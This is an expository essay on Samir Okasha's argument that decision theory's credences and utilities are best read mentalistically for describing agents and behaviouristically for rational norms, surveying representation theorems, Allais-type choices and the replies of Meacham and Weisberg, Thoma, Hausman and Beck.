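# Okasha on Behaviourist and Mentalist Readings of Decision Theory

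## Expected utility and the two ways of reading it

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what their choices will lead to. Its standard version, expected utility theory, models an agent using probabilities for how likely the agent takes various states of the world to be, and utilities for how good it takes the possible outcomes to be. Economists, psychologists and philosophers all use the theory and mostly agree about its mathematics, but they disagree about what these numbers are. Samir Okasha's *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2015) examines the view that they are real features of the agent's psychology and the view that they are only a convenient way of writing down its preferences. Okasha, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, prefers the first view for describing agents but argues that norms of rational choice require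 the second.

### The formula and the theorem

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{j} p(S_j)\, u(O_j)$$

Here $S_j$ is a state of the world that the agent does not control, $p(S_j)$ is its probability, and $u(O_j)$ is the utility of act $A$'s outcome in that state. Johanna Thoma's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat that has an even chance of being seaworthy. A year aboard has utility 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while staying at home has utility 100 either way. Living aboard has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so according to the theory, the person should choose the boat.

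Early writers used numbers like 200 to measure something familiar. Lara Buchak, in a second handbook chapter titled *Decision Theory*, traces the idea from Blaise Pascal, who valued gambles by the average money they pay, to Daniel Bernoulli, who noticed in 1738 that extra money brings less satisfaction to people who already have a lot of it. Bernoulli replaced money with the logarithm of a person's wealth, and used the same function for everyone. Later theorists wanted to let each person have their own utilities, for any kind of outcome, but it was then unclear how anyone could find out what those utilities were, since introspection does not obviously yield precise numbers.

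The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way round this in 1944. They started from preferences and worked back to utilities. A plain ranking of outcomes is too little to start from, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) makes clear. Take one gamble with even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another with even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers record only the order of the outcomes, a theorist may just as well write 10 in place of 5, and then the second gamble wins. Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore asked for the agent's preferences among lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities, and laid down four axioms for those preferences:

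- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B in the agent's eyes.
- Independence: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, it still does so when each of them becomes one prize in a lottery, with the same probability and with the same alternative prize C.

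Continuity implies that a person would accept some small chance of death for a trivial gain. People do this when they cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, though the implication can make continuity look too strong. Independence rests on the thought that whatever two lotteries have in common should not affect the choice between them.

A representation theorem shows that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The proof does not require the agent to calculate anything.

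Suppose Ana prefers a concert to a quiet dinner, and the dinner to working late. We assign a utility of 0 to working late, the worst outcome, and 1 to the concert, the best. We then offer her a lottery ticket that gives her the concert with some probability and working late otherwise, and adjust the probability until she is indifferent between the ticket and the dinner. If she is indifferent when the chance of the concert is 70%, the ticket's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the dinner's utility is also 0.7.

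The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. On a scale from 1 to 5, the dinner would have scored 3.8, still seven tenths of the way up. The theorem does not fix the zero or the unit, which are also arbitrary in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the ratios between differences in utility are the same on every scale. The 0.7 therefore does not measure how much Ana likes dinner in absolute terms, and it cannot be used to compare her with someone else who would accept the same ticket. She may love concerts, for example, while the other person merely dislikes them less than the alternatives.

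Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage derived them from preferences too, in a theorem published in 1954. His agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. Going for a walk without an umbrella, for instance, assigns a soaking to rain and a pleasant walk to dry weather. Savage defines "more likely" for an agent in terms of her preferences among acts. If Ana would rather have a prize depend on a coin landing heads than have the same prize depend on tails, then by his definition she thinks heads more likely. When her preferences satisfy his six axioms, exactly one probability function fits them, along with a utility function that is again unique except for its zero and unit. So if Ana is also indifferent between the dinner and an arrangement that gives her the concert if it rains tomorrow but makes her work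 late if it does not, her credence in rain (her degree of belief, expressed as a probability) is 0.7 as well.

### What the 0.7 might be

On the mentalist reading, credences and utilities are psychologically real states of the agent. How much Ana wants the dinner lies seven tenths of the way from how much she wants to work late to how much she wants the concert. That desire and her belief about the odds together cause her indifference between the dinner and the ticket, and an observer can use her indifference as evidence of both. On the behaviourist reading, credences and utilities merely represent the agent's preferences. The dinner's utility of 0.7 is then just the 70% on the ticket, assigned to the dinner as a number. It summarises Ana's indifference, so it cannot cause it. Okasha calls the two readings "mentalistic" and "behaviouristic". Other philosophers, including Thoma, call them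 "realist" and "constructivist".

The two readings differ most clearly when the utility given by the theorem differs from the supposed mental quantity. Imagine that Ana's desire for dinner lies halfway between the other two, at 0.5, but that she dislikes gambling and holds out for a 70% ticket. She could still satisfy all four axioms if she ranks every lottery by the average of some suitable nonlinear transformation of her desires. The theorem would still assign dinner a utility of 0.7. A mentalist has to say that this number misstates how much she wants the dinner, while a behaviourist doesn't accept that there is an underlying 0.5 for it to misstate. Thoma makes the general point that the theorems prove an agent *can* be represented as maximising expected utility, but other representations may also be possible, so a mentalist needs some further reason to think that this one captures the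 agent's actual beliefs and desires.

Probabilities raise the same difficulty. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* builds on an example from the philosopher Lyle Zynda, who replaces every probability $p$ with the number $9p + 1$. A credence of 0.7 becomes 7.3, which is not a probability. But if the rule for valuing acts also changes, so that each outcome with utility $u$ contributes $(9p + 1)u - u$, the sum is nine times the old expected utility and the ranking of acts stays the same. This is not a problem for behaviourists, since both versions represent the same preferences, but mentalists must say whether the two versions describe different minds or the same mind in different notation.

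Savage's definition of belief implies that someone who did not care at all how things turned out could not think heads more likely than tails, because they would be indifferent between all bets. Savage's axioms exclude such a person, but it will still seem to a mentalist that this person could think heads more likely.

### Why economists and philosophers differ

Economists have tended towards the behaviourist reading and philosophers towards the mentalist one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have traditionally distrusted claims about beliefs and desires that go beyond what preferences can establish, because they regard preference as the only attitude that behaviour directly reveals. The best-known version of this view is Paul Samuelson's 1938 idea of revealed preference, on which what a person prefers is a matter of what they would choose. In *Mentalism versus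 behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) observe that behaviourism has gone out of fashion in psychology but remains influential in economics. They defend mentalism and compare mental states to electrons, which scientists also accept without observing them directly.

Economists can take this view without being old-fashioned behaviourists. Thoma (2021) explains in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that people choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of duty or after long calculation, and that a theory can cover all of these cases if it does not specify the mechanism. Researchers have even applied the theory to rats and pigeons, with some success.

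Most philosophers instead want the theory to explain why a person acted, giving the person's reasons as well as the causes. David Lewis called decision theory "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". If preferring tea to coffee consists in choosing tea, the preference can hardly explain the choice. Frank Ramsey, who sketched a forerunner of Savage's theorem in 1926, wanted to measure degrees of belief and used bets to do so. Many philosophers still see the theorems this way, as methods for finding out about states that exist independently of choices.

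### Two claims that travel together

Behaviourism in decision theory often combines two claims, both of which appear in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of José Luis Bermúdez's book of that name. The first is that utility is simply a measure of preference. The second is that choice always reveals preference, so nobody can prefer one thing and choose another. A person can accept the first claim, which is about utilities, and still reject the second, which is about preferences.

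Suppose Ana judges the dinner and the 70% ticket to be equally good. This may be a real judgement, which she made before anyone offered her either and which she might fail to act on in a weak moment. Someone can accept this and still deny that she has a quantity of desire for dinner equal to 0.7. That person is a mentalist about preference and a behaviourist about utility. The position is consistent, and Okasha's definition of the behaviouristic reading allows it, because it treats credences and utilities as mere representations of preferences, whatever preferences may be. If someone adds that preferences are only choices, or dispositions to choose, then utilities only redescribe behaviour.

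The second claim matters for the axioms. If preferences are dispositions to choose, completeness is almost guaranteed, because a person who faces two options must end up with one of them. But completeness is a substantial demand if preferences are judgements. Thoma imagines a lifelong resident of Germany who has never considered whether Nebraska or Wyoming would be the better place to live, and who neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Completeness can also be a problem for the choice reading. In a case from the philosopher John Broome, it may require a preference between an orange and an apple-when-the-alternative-is-a-banana, which is a choice nobody can ever face.

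Functionalists take a middle position. They hold that utility is psychologically real, but that it is, at least in part, whatever plays a certain role in producing preferences. Buchak classes them as constructivists because they define utility by way of preference, while Thoma classes them as realists because they think utility exists in the mind. Since someone can be both a mentalist and a constructivist in Buchak's sense, Buchak can report that constructivist views are now the most popular while Okasha says that philosophers typically take the mentalist side.

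### Describing agents and setting norms

Decision theory is used descriptively, to explain or predict what agents do, and normatively, to say what a rational agent should prefer or choose. Buchak counts a third, interpretive use, in which a philosopher assumes that a person is roughly rational and infers the person's beliefs and desires from their actions. In a two-way division, this use counts as descriptive because it aims to find out what the person's mind is actually like.

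In the 1950s the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that shows how the descriptive and normative uses of the theory can diverge. In a version with a hundred numbered tickets, the first choice is between 2,400 dollars for certain and a lottery in which ticket 1 pays nothing, tickets 2 to 34 pay 2,500 dollars and the rest pay 2,400. Many people take the certain sum. In the second choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people now choose the option with a chance of 2,500 dollars. Only tickets that pay the same under both options have changed, so this pattern violates independence, and no assignment of utilities to the sums of money will fit it. The pattern is a failed prediction if the theory is used descriptively, and psychologists have responded with rival theories such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory. Someone using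 the theory normatively can conclude either that these people are making a mistake or that rationality doesn't require independence.

How one reads utility affects what the norm "maximise expected utility" can mean. It might be an instruction to choose the act with the highest expectation given the utilities one already has, or to have preferences that some utility function fits, which amounts to obeying the axioms. A mentalist can give either instruction, and can say that people who choose as Allais described have utilities but fail to maximise their expectation. A behaviourist can give only the second, because on the behaviourist reading people whose preferences break the axioms have no utilities to maximise.

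## Okasha's divided verdict: mentalism for description, behaviourism for norms

Okasha argues that the mentalist reading of decision theory is "preferable" for descriptive purposes, which allows that the behaviourist reading might still be of some descriptive use. Okasha's claim about normative purposes is stronger: "the behaviouristic interpretation cannot be dispensed with". This means that the behaviourist reading does something there that no other reading can. It need not be sufficient by itself, and the claim does not imply that beliefs and desires are unreal in normative contexts.

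Okasha's abstract gives these conclusions but not the arguments for them. The arguments below are reconstructions from the literature Okasha cites and other work on the same question, and the examples are not Okasha's.

### What real beliefs and desires would explain

On the behaviourist reading, the dinner's utility of 0.7 only summarises Ana's indifference, so it can't explain that indifference. Some economists accept this. Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, quotes Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's remark that the terms "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. If so, saying that Ana chose something because it maximised her utility just repeats that she chose it.

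The number can still be useful for prediction. Suppose Ana is also indifferent between a film and a ticket that gives her a 40% chance of the concert and otherwise makes her work late. The film's utility is then 0.4. A gamble with even chances of the concert and the film has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, so the theory predicts that Ana will find it exactly as good as the dinner, even if nobody has ever offered it to her. Thoma calls this a thin kind of explanation, which fits a single choice into a pattern of choices, and defends it by quoting the economist Ian Little's remark that a map of England explains the terrain, although the map-maker used only the terrain to draw it. A mentalist can accept the comparison and add that explaining why the hills on the map are where they are takes geology.

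On the mentalist reading, the missing explanation is causal. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, cite Okasha when they describe credences as real mental states that, alongside utilities, causally explain behaviour. In *Preferences*, Guala gives an example in which the same choice has different causes. Tony and Vincent both go to Pizza Bella Napoli, Vincent because he likes it best and Tony because he believes that Pizza Vesuvio, which he prefers, is closed. If someone phones to say that Vesuvio is open, we should expect Tony to turn round and Vincent to keep walking.

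This example poses the greatest problem for anyone who infers preferences from single choices. A behaviourist in Okasha's sense has more evidence to use, since Tony's preferences among other options, such as bets on whether Vesuvio is open, will differ from Vincent's. The behaviourist can also record that Tony's preferences shift after the phone call, but a mentalist can explain that they shift because the call changed his beliefs and not his desires.

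Mental states also help to explain mistaken choices. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2010) mention people who drive three extra miles to save ten cents a gallon on petrol, even though the driving costs more than they save. Many people will also cross town to pay 40 dollars instead of 50 for groceries, but not to pay 2,285 dollars instead of 2,295 for a computer. A mentalist can say that these people want to save money but that some habit or bias interferes. A behaviourist can say that they especially value saving money on groceries. But if every impulse and habit goes into utility, utility becomes, in Meacham and Weisberg's words, "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out".

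Besides the Allais pattern, Meacham and Weisberg cite experiments that found widespread violations of transitivity, and they conclude that rivals such as prospect theory predict choices better than expected utility theory does. The descriptive argument favours treating beliefs and desires as real causes, but it doesn't show that people combine them by taking expectations.

### Where the expectation rule comes from

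Only a mentalist can tell people to maximise the expectation of utilities they already have. Thoma's handbook chapter explains how people can use this norm to make decisions as well as to evaluate them afterwards. If Ana can tell by introspection how strongly she believes and desires things, she can work out which act to choose without examining the pattern of her preferences. An observer who knows the same quantities can call her irrational if she chooses something else. The behaviourist's norm makes the theory an account of coherent preferences rather than of how to pursue one's ends.

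The mentalist's norm needs a justification, but the representation theorems don't supply one through the following argument, because "utility" changes its meaning between the premises and the conclusion. The argument is that our preferences ought to obey the axioms, and anyone whose preferences obey them maximises expected utility, so we ought to maximise expected utility.

Suppose that Ben's real strengths of desire for three outcomes are 0, 45 and 100. He ranks gambles by the expected square root of these strengths, rather than by expected strength itself. He can choose either the middle outcome for certain or an even chance of the worst or the best.

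| Option | Expected strength of desire | Expected square root |
|---|---|---|
| The middle outcome for certain | 45 | 6.7 |
| An even chance of the worst or the best | 50 | 5 |

Ben takes the middle outcome, although the gamble has the higher expected strength of desire. Yet his preferences obey all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Every lottery gets a single number, so his ranking is complete and transitive. That number changes smoothly as the probabilities change, which gives continuity. If we mix two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion, we add the same amount to both, so their order stays the same, as independence requires.

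The theorem therefore applies to Ben. If we set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, the theorem assigns the middle outcome a utility of 0.67, because Ben is indifferent between that outcome and a 67% chance of the best. But he desires the middle outcome with a strength of only 0.45 on the same scale. Ben therefore maximises the expectation of the theorem's utilities but not of his strengths of desire. The two rules lead to different choices between the middle outcome and a gamble on the best and worst outcomes whenever the chance of the best is between 45% and 67%.

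Square roots are only one example. An agent who squared the strengths would also obey the axioms, but would be eager to gamble where Ben is cautious. Richard Pettigrew (2014), in *Buchak on risk and rationality II*, makes the same point about Savage's theorem, which he calls "agnostic" between the ordinary expectation rule and a squared variant.

A mentalist could reply that we were wrong about Ben, and that if he requires a 67% chance, his desire for the middle outcome must be 0.67. But this lets his preferences among gambles settle how strong his desires are. Everyone who obeys the axioms then maximises expected utility automatically, and the mentalist is left with the behaviourist's norm. The mentalist could instead insist that the strength of Ben's desire is 0.45 and call him irrational, but this requires an argument besides the theorem. Arguments against violating the axioms will not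 help, because Ben violates none of them.

The behaviourist has no gap to close, because the norm is only to have preferences that obey the axioms, and Ben's do. On this reconstruction, normative theory needs the behaviourist reading because the theorem connects the axioms to maximising expected utility only when "utility" means the number that the theorem constructs.

The example assumes that strengths of desire have a scale independent of choices between gambles. A mentalist who denies this can't describe Ben's case, but also has no independent quantity whose expectation Ben ought to maximise.

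### Whether the theorems can justify any norm

In a paper Okasha cites, Meacham and Weisberg argue that representation theorems can't provide the foundations of normative decision theory. In one of their examples, Jones has a glass of single malt whisky, and drinking it has the highest expected utility of all his options, but he pours it down the sink. If rationality requires only that some expected utility maximiser could have had his preferences, Jones may have done nothing wrong, since a puritan could have the same preferences.

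We can use the argument from the theorem to criticise Jones only if we add a premise that Meacham and Weisberg call Representation Accuracy. It states that if we can describe an agent's preferences as maximising expected utility with a unique probability function and utility function, then those functions describe the agent's actual degrees of belief and utilities. Ben is a counterexample if his case is possible. Meacham and Weisberg's own counterexample is Sherlock Holmes, who suffers a blow to the head and acquires Moriarty's credences and utilities while his preferences stay the same. Holmes now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and believes that a certain plan would endanger her, yet he prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow. Anyone who objects that no mind could work like this is relying on a further claim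 about how belief, desire and preference connect, and would have to defend it.

Meacham and Weisberg think that Representation Accuracy fails both as an empirical claim and as a definition. The empirical claim lacks evidence because it concerns people whose preferences obey every axiom, and psychologists have never observed such people. If Representation Accuracy is instead a definition, the norm can't guide anyone. People who break the axioms have no "utilities" in the defined sense, so the norm does not apply to them, and people who obey the axioms already satisfy it.

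Credences cause similar trouble. The philosopher David Christensen tried to replace Representation Accuracy with a norm: someone who is more confident of B than of A ought to prefer staking a prize on B. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this does not single out credences that behave like probabilities. Replace each probability $p$ below 1 with

$$f(p) = \frac{1}{1-p} - 2$$

and 0 becomes −1, a half becomes 0, and three quarters becomes 2. Like Zynda's $9p + 1$, these numbers are not probabilities, but they put propositions in the same order and so favour the same bets. Zynda's own response is that only the order was ever real. Meacham and Weisberg find this too little to explain how people think. Hardly anyone needs to deliberate about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing between Bush and Dick Cheney as the likelier alien takes longer, presumably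 because the two credences are closer together.

A defender of the theorems might claim only that we ought to behave *as if* we maximised expected utility. This is close to the behaviourist's norm, and Meacham and Weisberg say that it "gives up the game". It requires only that our preferences obey the axioms, which the argument assumed at the start, so the theorem adds nothing.

Meacham and Weisberg's case therefore supports one part of Okasha's conclusion and weakens another. It supports the claim that mentalists can't get the expectation rule from a representation theorem. It also leaves the behaviourist's norm intact, but only the axioms can justify that norm, and people who choose as Allais described will want a reason to accept independence. Meacham and Weisberg also favour a "modest" alternative, in which we defend the expectation rule as we would a claim in ethics, by weighing arguments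 for and against it and testing it on cases. Mentalists can do this too, so if it worked, normative theory wouldn't need the behaviourist reading.

### How much advice the behaviourist norm gives

The behaviourist norm may also be too weak to help anyone choose. Meacham and Weisberg discuss the instruction to have degrees of belief and utilities in the sense that a representation theorem defines. This instruction doesn't settle which option to take, since every option maximises expected utility for *some* pair of probability and utility functions. The review of Bermúdez's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses a similar complaint, that a consistency norm has too little force because it can't restrict what someone chooses in a new situation. If Ana has to choose between two jobs unlike anything she has considered before, she can take either and remain consistent.

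The norm does restrict combinations of preferences. If the dinner is at 0.7 and the film at 0.4, Ana breaks the axioms by strictly preferring the dinner to the even gamble between the concert and the film. But she could restore consistency by revising her view of the dinner, the film or the gamble, and the axioms give her no reason to revise one rather than another.

Even this restriction can disappear if we describe the outcomes finely enough. Thoma's handbook chapter considers an agent who prefers *b* to *a*, *c* to *b*, and *a* to *c*, in violation of transitivity. If we count "*a* when the alternative is *b*" and "*a* when the alternative is *c*" as different outcomes, the cycle is gone. Philosophers have proposed several rules to prevent this:

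- Broome would let us treat two outcomes as different only if it is not irrational to prefer one to the other.
- Philip Pettit would do so only if they differ in some quality the agent cares about, where caring is not itself a matter of preferences among outcomes.
- James Dreier would do so only if the agent strictly prefers one of them in some circumstances.

Pettit's rule relies on the kind of attitude that behaviourists hoped to avoid, and Broome's requires a prior judgement about which preferences are rational. Dreier's rule uses only preferences, but it can allow finer distinctions than the other two, and when it does, the axioms rule out less.

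These complaints don't refute Okasha, because a weak norm may still be the only one the axioms support. But they do limit the behaviourist reading's role, which may be indispensable only for judging whether someone's preferences fit together. Someone deciding which act to choose needs more than that, and a strength of desire that she has before choosing would provide it.

### An argument that starts from desire

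A mentalist who wants to call Ben irrational needs a reason to maximise expected strength of desire in particular. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, gives the simple reason that a good decision rule should consider every outcome an act might have and weight each in proportion to its probability. But Ben does this too, and departs from the mentalist's rule only in taking the square roots of the strengths of desire first.

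Pettigrew has an argument that does bear on Ben. Suppose all you want is as much wine as possible, and you estimate that the bottle on your left holds more than the one on your right. Preferring the one on your right would seem irrational. For most mentalists, utility covers everything an agent cares about, so a rational agent should prefer the act for which their best estimate of utility is higher. Pettigrew then draws on the mathematician Bruno de Finetti to argue that the best estimate of a quantity is its expectation. As Thoma explains in a handbook chapter, anyone who estimates in another way could have been closer to the truth however things turned out.

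Ben's numbers show how this can happen. He is indifferent between the even gamble and a certain outcome that he desires at strength 25, since the square root of 25 is 5. Suppose that 25 is also his estimate of what the gamble will bring him, and that his credence that it will pay is 0.5. We can score his errors by dividing strengths by 100 and adding the squared distance of his credence from the truth (1 if the gamble pays, 0 if it doesn't) to the squared distance of his estimate from the actual result. Ben's credence of 0.5 and estimate of 0.25 score 0.8125 if the gamble pays and 0.3125 if it doesn't. A credence of 0.375 with an estimate of 0.375 scores about 0.781 and 0.281, which is lower in both cases. No pair scores lower in both cases than a credence of 0.5 with an estimate of 0.5, which is the gamble's expectation.

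Ben can reply that he estimates the gamble at 50, as everyone should, not 25, but that he also wants to avoid risking the worst outcome and is willing to give up 5 for that. The mentalist will answer that if utility covers everything Ben cares about, he has no further reason to give up utility for safety. Ben may say that his strengths of desire cover how much he cares about each outcome, while his caution concerns how the possible outcomes are spread. The argument succeeds only if a rational agent can't care about the spread for its own sake, and the wine example doesn't establish that. Someone who wants only wine might still prefer a bottle that is nearly half full to an even chance of a full one or an empty one.

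If Pettigrew's argument works, it undermines Okasha's normative claim but not his descriptive one. Mentalists would then have a norm that needs no representation theorem and gives real advice, and they could tell Ben that he should have taken the gamble. The behaviourist reading would still have a practical use, because we can check preferences against the axioms without knowing how strong anyone's desires are, but it would no longer be indispensable. If the argument fails because caution like Ben's is rational, then rationality does not require maximising expected strength of desire, and a mentalist who still wants expected utility theory as a norm will have to use the behaviourist's version.

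## Rival positions on whether explanation needs real beliefs and desires

Economists and philosophers were already arguing about whether decision theory describes minds when Okasha wrote, and most of them have continued without answering him. Dietrich and List come closest to a reply. They had seen his paper in manuscript, and in a footnote they agree with him that a mentalist reading suits explanation and call his view of norms more provocative. Thoma and Guala each cite him only in their notes, and neither tries to refute him.

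Much of this argument is about preferences, whereas Okasha's two readings concern credences and utilities. Since someone can be a mentalist about preference and a behaviourist about utility, establishing mentalism about preference would establish only part of Okasha's case.

### An economics of choice alone

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended the most radical behaviourism in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008). As Dietrich and List summarise the view, economists should test their theories only against people's choices, and a theory has no content beyond what it implies about choices. It should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something. The strongest support for this view comes from what economists want to know. If two theories imply the same purchases at every possible price, no prediction about purchases could give an economist a reason to prefer one. Gul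 and Pesendorfer can still accept that people have minds, because they deny only that mental states belong in economics.

Dietrich and List reply that a theory can be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. The evidence a science uses also changes over time, and economists could add verbal reports or physiological data to theirs.

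They use a case from the economist Amartya Sen to illustrate what choices leave out. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium. When only the medium and the small remain, the guest takes the small. No ranking of the apples alone fits both choices. We could say that the guest has preferences over apples-in-a-context, or that the guest likes big apples but follows a rule against taking the biggest. Both accounts fit the choices at dinner, but they lead us to expect different answers if we ask the guest why, and perhaps different choices elsewhere.

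Dietrich and List's argument for mentalism relies on a rule they find throughout science. If our best theory of a subject requires something to exist, we should provisionally believe that it exists, unless we have reason to doubt the theory. The standard theory of particle physics required the Higgs boson long before anyone detected one. Nearly all economic theories of choice contain something that moves the agent to act, which is the role of preference, and something that represents the world to the agent, which is the role of belief. Functionalists hold that playing such a role makes a state mental. Dietrich and List need only the weaker claim that playing the role is good evidence that a state is mental.

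The argument supports mentalism in general more than it supports expected utility theory. Choices like those Allais described are a reason to doubt that theory, and its rivals also include preferences and beliefs but need not combine them by taking expectations. The argument also depends on the assumption that the preferences in these theories function as desires, which Thoma denies.

### Coffee on one day, tea on the next

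Thoma accepts that people have beliefs and desires and that these explain what they do. But she claims that we should read the preferences in a decision-theoretic model as actual or hypothetical choices, not as beliefs or desires.

In her main example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, though both are available on both days. Her flatmate can easily explain this by saying that she prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and thought tea would make her less nervous.

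Now suppose the flatmate wants a model with consistent preferences. If the outcomes are just "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea", her choices are consistent only if she is indifferent between them. But she isn't, because she would have made the same choice each day even if he had mislaid the drink she wanted and she had to look for it. So he has to include the meeting and the caffeine in the outcomes. To cover other mornings, he must also add how good the coffee is, whether the milk is running low, whether she is late, and whether she wants to impress a tea drinker who is there. The model then has preferences between very detailed outcomes, while the flatmate explained her choices by her liking for coffee and her wish to stay calm.

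Thoma then argues that a detailed preference explains very little by itself. If a child swaps one picture card for another and, when asked why, says "because I preferred it", we still don't know whether the child chose the card because it was prettier or because it completed a set. Even with a full description of the card, we couldn't tell which features attracted the child and which the child merely put up with.

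We can often infer the simpler desires from patterns across many detailed preferences, and we can do this just as well if the preferences are only choices. A mentalist might object that inferring desires from mental preferences is safer than inferring them from behaviour. Thoma replies that mental preferences and behaviour differ only when someone acts against her preference, and in that case the preference doesn't explain what she did.

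So far the mentalist has gained nothing, and Thoma thinks mentalism also has a drawback. On an ordinary morning she is half asleep and thinks only of coffee. She has never formed an attitude to drinking coffee on a day with no meeting, when she isn't late and there is enough milk. If the model's preferences have to be mental states, the model doesn't apply to her, even though her choices fit it perfectly. The mentalist can't dismiss such choices as mindless, because she drank the coffee intentionally and for a reason, and doing so may well have served her desires best.

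Perhaps nobody chooses so consistently without weighing everything up, at least unconsciously. Thoma answers that people can learn habits that keep them consistent, such as thinking twice about coffee before a meeting. If unconscious weighing does take place, we can suppose it leads straight to a choice. Adding a detailed preference between the two explains nothing more.

Thoma extends the argument to utilities and probabilities. Those who think that these merely represent preferences must read them behaviourally once preferences are taken to be choices, while those who think that they are independent mental quantities still have to attach them to the same detailed outcomes. She concedes that showing how preferences arise from credences and utilities could explain something where people do have such states. A mentalist like Okasha needs this kind of explanation, but Thoma doubts that it is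 worth the loss of generality.

The extension seems weaker for credences than for utilities. Ana's credence of 0.7 in rain is an attitude to something simple, and a model can include it in that form, whereas the utility of an outcome has to account for whatever might affect her choice. Someone could accept Thoma's argument about utilities and still think that many probabilities in our models describe real beliefs.

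### How much detail a preference needs

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has long argued that preferences in economics are "total subjective comparative evaluations". They rank alternatives, as the agent understands them, by everything the agent finds relevant to the choice. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, answers Thoma by treating the detail as a matter of idealisation. To explain her choices of coffee and tea, we need only distinguish days when she has to stay calm from days when she doesn't. These alternatives are still fairly simple, so someone could have attitudes to them. Preferences between them won't hold in every context, but they need to hold only in the contexts that matter for the purpose at hand.

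He adds that choices are no more detailed than desires. Thoma's choices were just to drink coffee one day and tea the next. An observer who has recorded her drinks for weeks will still be surprised when a sore throat leads her to have tea on a quiet day.

Hausman also objects to defining preference as choice. He has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If preferring toast means actually choosing it over bran flakes, he doesn't prefer it. If it means never choosing bran flakes when toast is available, he does prefer it, but by the same reasoning he also prefers bran flakes to toast. A behaviourist can avoid this by appealing to what Hausman would choose. But Hausman would choose toast only if he believed it was on offer, and he thinks a disposition to choose that depends on a belief is already a mental preference.

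Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, anticipates the point about belief by accepting a limited mentalism, on which we describe an agent's options according to what the agent believes about them. On this view, Tony, who thinks Pizza Vesuvio is closed, is not choosing Bella Napoli over Vesuvio. Hausman finds it awkward that Tony and Vincent, who walk into the same restaurant, then count as making different choices, and that we can no longer observe what they chose between.

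In her short *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma agrees that idealisation is often harmless and often lets us use fairly simple outcomes. She now argues that the level of detail at which someone's choices are consistent need not be the level at which it makes sense to credit that person with mental preferences. She concludes that we should choose outcomes that fit the choices, and only then ask which mental states best explain the pattern.

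This claim is weaker than the claim that detailed preferences are usually not in the mind, and it is easier to defend. It also leaves room for Hausman's view. When the two levels match, as they may for someone comparing three cars on a shortlist, a mentalist model can both fit her choices and explain them. Thoma expects such cases to be uncommon, but how common they are is an empirical question.

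### Whether choices can do the causal work

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, defends mentalism against Thoma and other recent behaviourists. He asks why a preference has to resemble an everyday desire to be mental. Some mechanism in Thoma leads her to choose coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings. Beck proposes calling this whole mechanism her preference, even though she is unaware of most of it and the part that responds to meetings is idle on most mornings.

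Thoma objected that a preference of this sort explains nothing. Beck agrees that it explains little about a single cup of coffee, but thinks it explains more about a large set of choices, because it rules out every mechanism that couldn't have produced them all. Suppose we have watched her only on days without meetings, and we assign coffee a higher utility than tea in all circumstances. This assignment perfectly summarizes the choices we observed, but it is false as a claim about the mechanism, since the real one would lead her to choose tea before a meeting.

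The example works against someone who equates preferences with past choices. Thoma includes hypothetical choices, so she can also say that the assignment is wrong, because it misstates what would happen on the day of a meeting. But she can't treat the utilities as information about what produces the choices without going beyond the model. She thinks investigating what produces them is a separate inquiry, while Beck thinks it is part of what economists are doing when they assign utilities.

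Beck argues against the behaviourist claim that choices can explain other choices. Some behaviourists base this claim on the theory that one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. Someone who chooses coffee over tea will, if she obeys the independence axiom, also choose a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. If an intervention changed only the first choice, say by making her hand land on the tea when she reached for the coffee, we would still expect her to pick the coin toss for coffee, because whatever produces her choices is unchanged. To alter both choices, we would have to alter their common cause, which Beck thinks is what economists mean by a preference.

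He also borrows a case from Guala in which neither Tony nor Vince gives money for a Christmas fair. Vince hates such fairs. Tony would like one but believes nobody else will contribute, and he regrets that it won't take place. His regret suggests that he would pay if he expected his neighbours to. A behaviourist can record that Tony starts paying once they do, but has no obvious reason to treat his earlier regret as a sign that he would.

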